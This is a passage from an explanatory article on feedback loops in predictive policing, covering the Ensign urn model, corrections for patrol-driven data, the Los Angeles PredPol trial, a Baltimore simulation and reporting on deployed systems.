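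Even a slight difference in rates changes the limit. Ensign and colleagues proved that if a visit to A finds a crime 10 per cent of the time and a visit to B 11 per cent of the time, B's share of patrols tends to 100 per cent. Each recorded crime makes later visits to the same place more likely, and those visits record more crime, so B's small advantage compounds.

This result describes the very long run. On average, by the time A's balls have multiplied by a factor F, B's have multiplied by F to the power 1.1. Starting from 50 balls each, B needs about 7,100 new incidents to reach 60 per cent of the urn and about 1.7 trillion to reach 90 per cent. At one visit a day, reaching 60 per cent takes more than 180 years. B's share grows much faster when the rates differ more. With rates of 10 and 20 per cent, B reaches 90 per cent after about 4,400 new incidents, although it has only two thirds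 of the crime.

When crime rates are equal, there is thus run divergence, because identical systems settle on different shares by luck. When the rates differ, every run ends at the same extreme, so comparing runs would not reveal the problem. That extreme is a mistake if patrols are supposed to match each district's share of crime. But a learner rewarded only for finding crimes should always visit B, just as the greedy learner should always choose the better of two options.

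### Reports from residents

Reported incidents weaken the loop because they arrive from both districts every day, wherever the officer goes. Suppose the districts have equal crime, and discovered and reported incidents count equally. If A receives a share x of the patrols, it supplies (1 + x)/3 of the new records on average. At x = 0.6, that is 53 per cent. An extra percentage point of patrols adds a third of a point to A's share of new records, compared with a full point when all the data come from patrols. With reported incidents included, the loop gain is well below 1, so the old imbalance fades.

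Some exaggeration remains when the rates are unequal. For the districts with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the model's formula gives B 53.6 per cent of patrols in the long run, about one percentage point more than the correct share of 52.4 per cent. Without reports, B would eventually receive all the patrols.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated the urn with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They compared the area that had the most recorded drug incidents first with the area that had the second most, and then with a randomly chosen area. Each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing in each round, to imitate software that trains only on recent data. In the table, the last column comes from their formula and the rest from their data and simulations.

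| Area compared with the top one | Top area's share of past records | Correct share of patrols | Long-run share, discovered incidents only | Long-run share, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second place | 61.6% | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Random | 98.9% | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

Forgetting can also make a district disappear from the data. Once its last ball is gone, the officer cannot draw its colour again unless residents report crime there.

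### Discounting what patrols were sent to find

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards discovered incidents in proportion to how often police visit the district. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if it is from the other district.

Suppose A gets 90 of every 100 visits and B gets 10, and each visit has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime. On average, the officer finds nine crimes in A and one in B. She keeps a tenth of those from A and nine tenths from B, which leaves an average of 0.9 from each. The records now show equal crime rates, but she has discarded more than four fifths of the crimes she found.

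Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. Reported incidents don't need this adjustment, so the correction in the combined model counts them at full weight, including those from the district the officer doesn't visit. Each district then contributes in proportion to its crime rate whether or not the officer goes there.

With this change, the simulated urns appeared to converge to the correct shares. Ensign and colleagues then applied the correction to PredPol by filtering its input, leaving the program unchanged. They ran 300 simulated years per setting, training PredPol on the previous 180 days of incidents. PredPol's allocations fluctuated wildly from run to run without the filter, but stayed around the correct shares with it, though they were still noisy.

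The correction removes the effect of unequal patrols, but not of unequal recording. If officers record the incidents they see twice as often in A as in B, the corrected urn will send two thirds of patrols to A even when crime is equal. Ensign and colleagues assumed that both discoveries and reports track true crime rates, and they warned that their remedies may fail if this assumption is wrong.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

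The best-known field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 target areas, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm picked the areas on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the rest. The officers did not know which kind of map they had.

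*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on days with and without the algorithm. It found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people arrested, either across the divisions or inside the target areas. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise significantly on algorithm days, but arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled.

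| Division | Arrests in target areas, analyst → algorithm | Arrests per recorded crime there, analyst → algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 → 61 | 14.9% → 8.5% |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for fewer algorithm days) | 34 → 57 | 7.0% → 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 → 208 | 10.3% → 10.7% |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to better forecasts, because the areas the algorithm chose had more crime and arrests per crime did not rise significantly. But if the patrols themselves led police to record more crime, dividing arrests by recorded crime would hide part of the feedback loop.

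The arrest numbers are also too small to rule out a moderate effect. In Southwest's target areas, Black people made up 70 per cent of arrests among the three groups on analyst days and 76 per cent on algorithm days. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

More importantly, the trial could not detect the feedback loop, because both kinds of day alternated within the same divisions. Any distortion that patrols added to the records would have affected later days of both kinds. The analysts may also have had the same biases as the algorithm. Detecting the loop would require assigning whole districts to one method for many months and comparing how their patrols changed. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledged that their results do not show whether arrests were already biased, and that they had no data on stops and searches.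 Brantingham and Mohler disclosed in the published version that they were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

### Burglaries and drug crimes

Brantingham and colleagues also object that the simulations do not match how police forces use such software. They argue that most place-based systems forecast crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery. The Los Angeles algorithm used burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Any feedback would then direct patrols towards places where residents call for help.

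The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data included reports of drug crime that led to no arrest. This answers the narrower complaint that the study used only arrests, but drug crime is still not comparable to burglary, which usually has a victim who wants to report it. The two sides are closer than they seem, since Brantingham and colleagues said that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses data on arrests or on crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

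Resident reports can also be biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which districts whose residents reported fewer crimes received fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their true crime rate. The simulation had no patrol feedback, so the bias came entirely from the reports.

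The urn also leaves out deterrence, the main purpose of a patrol. If officers deter burglaries, residents of the patrolled area report fewer of them, and the next forecast falls. The strength of this corrective feedback is uncertain. In Los Angeles, crime fell by an estimated 7.4 per cent at average patrol levels with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 per cent with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports that a randomised trial by the research organisation RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

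### A simulation with Baltimore's crime records

Semsar and colleagues replaced the urn's constant crime rates with real records from Baltimore. They simulated patrols by 40 or 400 officers over the 300 days from 1 January 2019. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a given crime, so two officers had a 75 per cent chance and three had an 87.5 per cent chance. In four of the eight settings, residents also reported 40 per cent of crimes.

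They compared PredPol with two versions of a simpler hotspot method, which maps where past crimes were densest. One used the last month of data, and the other used the whole record, starting a year before the simulation. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest average gap in patrol share between Black and white neighbourhoods in five. But its patrols became less evenly spread over time in all eight, compared with six for the one-month version and three for the whole-record version.

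Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only aggravated assaults, but in most settings they shifted towards white neighbourhoods when it used all recorded crimes. Some racial gaps shrank for a time because patrols were moving towards the group that had received fewer at first. The steady growth in the urn model is therefore not a reliable guide to a city where crime patterns change.

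It is harder to judge how much of the concentration came from feedback, because no setting gave the algorithms the complete crime record every day. Doing so would have removed the loop while keeping the changes in real crime. The simulation also assumed that patrols do not deter crime and that residents of every neighbourhood are equally likely to report it.

### Predictions and systems in use

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined predictions that PredPol had made for police forces. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, the Latino share of the population in the recommended areas was three times the city average, and the share of low-income residents was twice the average. In Elgin, Illinois, the neighbourhoods with the fewest predictions were richer than average. Predictions can differ by race even if, as the company has said, the algorithm uses no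 data on race, because the locations of past incidents can carry the same information. These disparities alone don't establish that feedback caused them, since differences in crime or in reporting could also do so.

Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that two Californian police forces, in Milpitas and Richmond, ended their contracts with PredPol. More recent controversies mostly concern systems that score people instead of places. Liberty Investigates found, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, that the English city of Bristol had dropped at least two such models because council staff no longer trusted them. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on automated risk profiling in policing, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026). That demand is also mainly about profiling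 people.

In February 2026, researchers at the University of South Florida and the police in Sarasota began a pilot of a system meant to forecast crime and help position patrols in real time, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал in *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*. Police records alone would be a poor test of such a system, because a wrong forecast can look accurate if officers record more crime wherever the forecast sends them.
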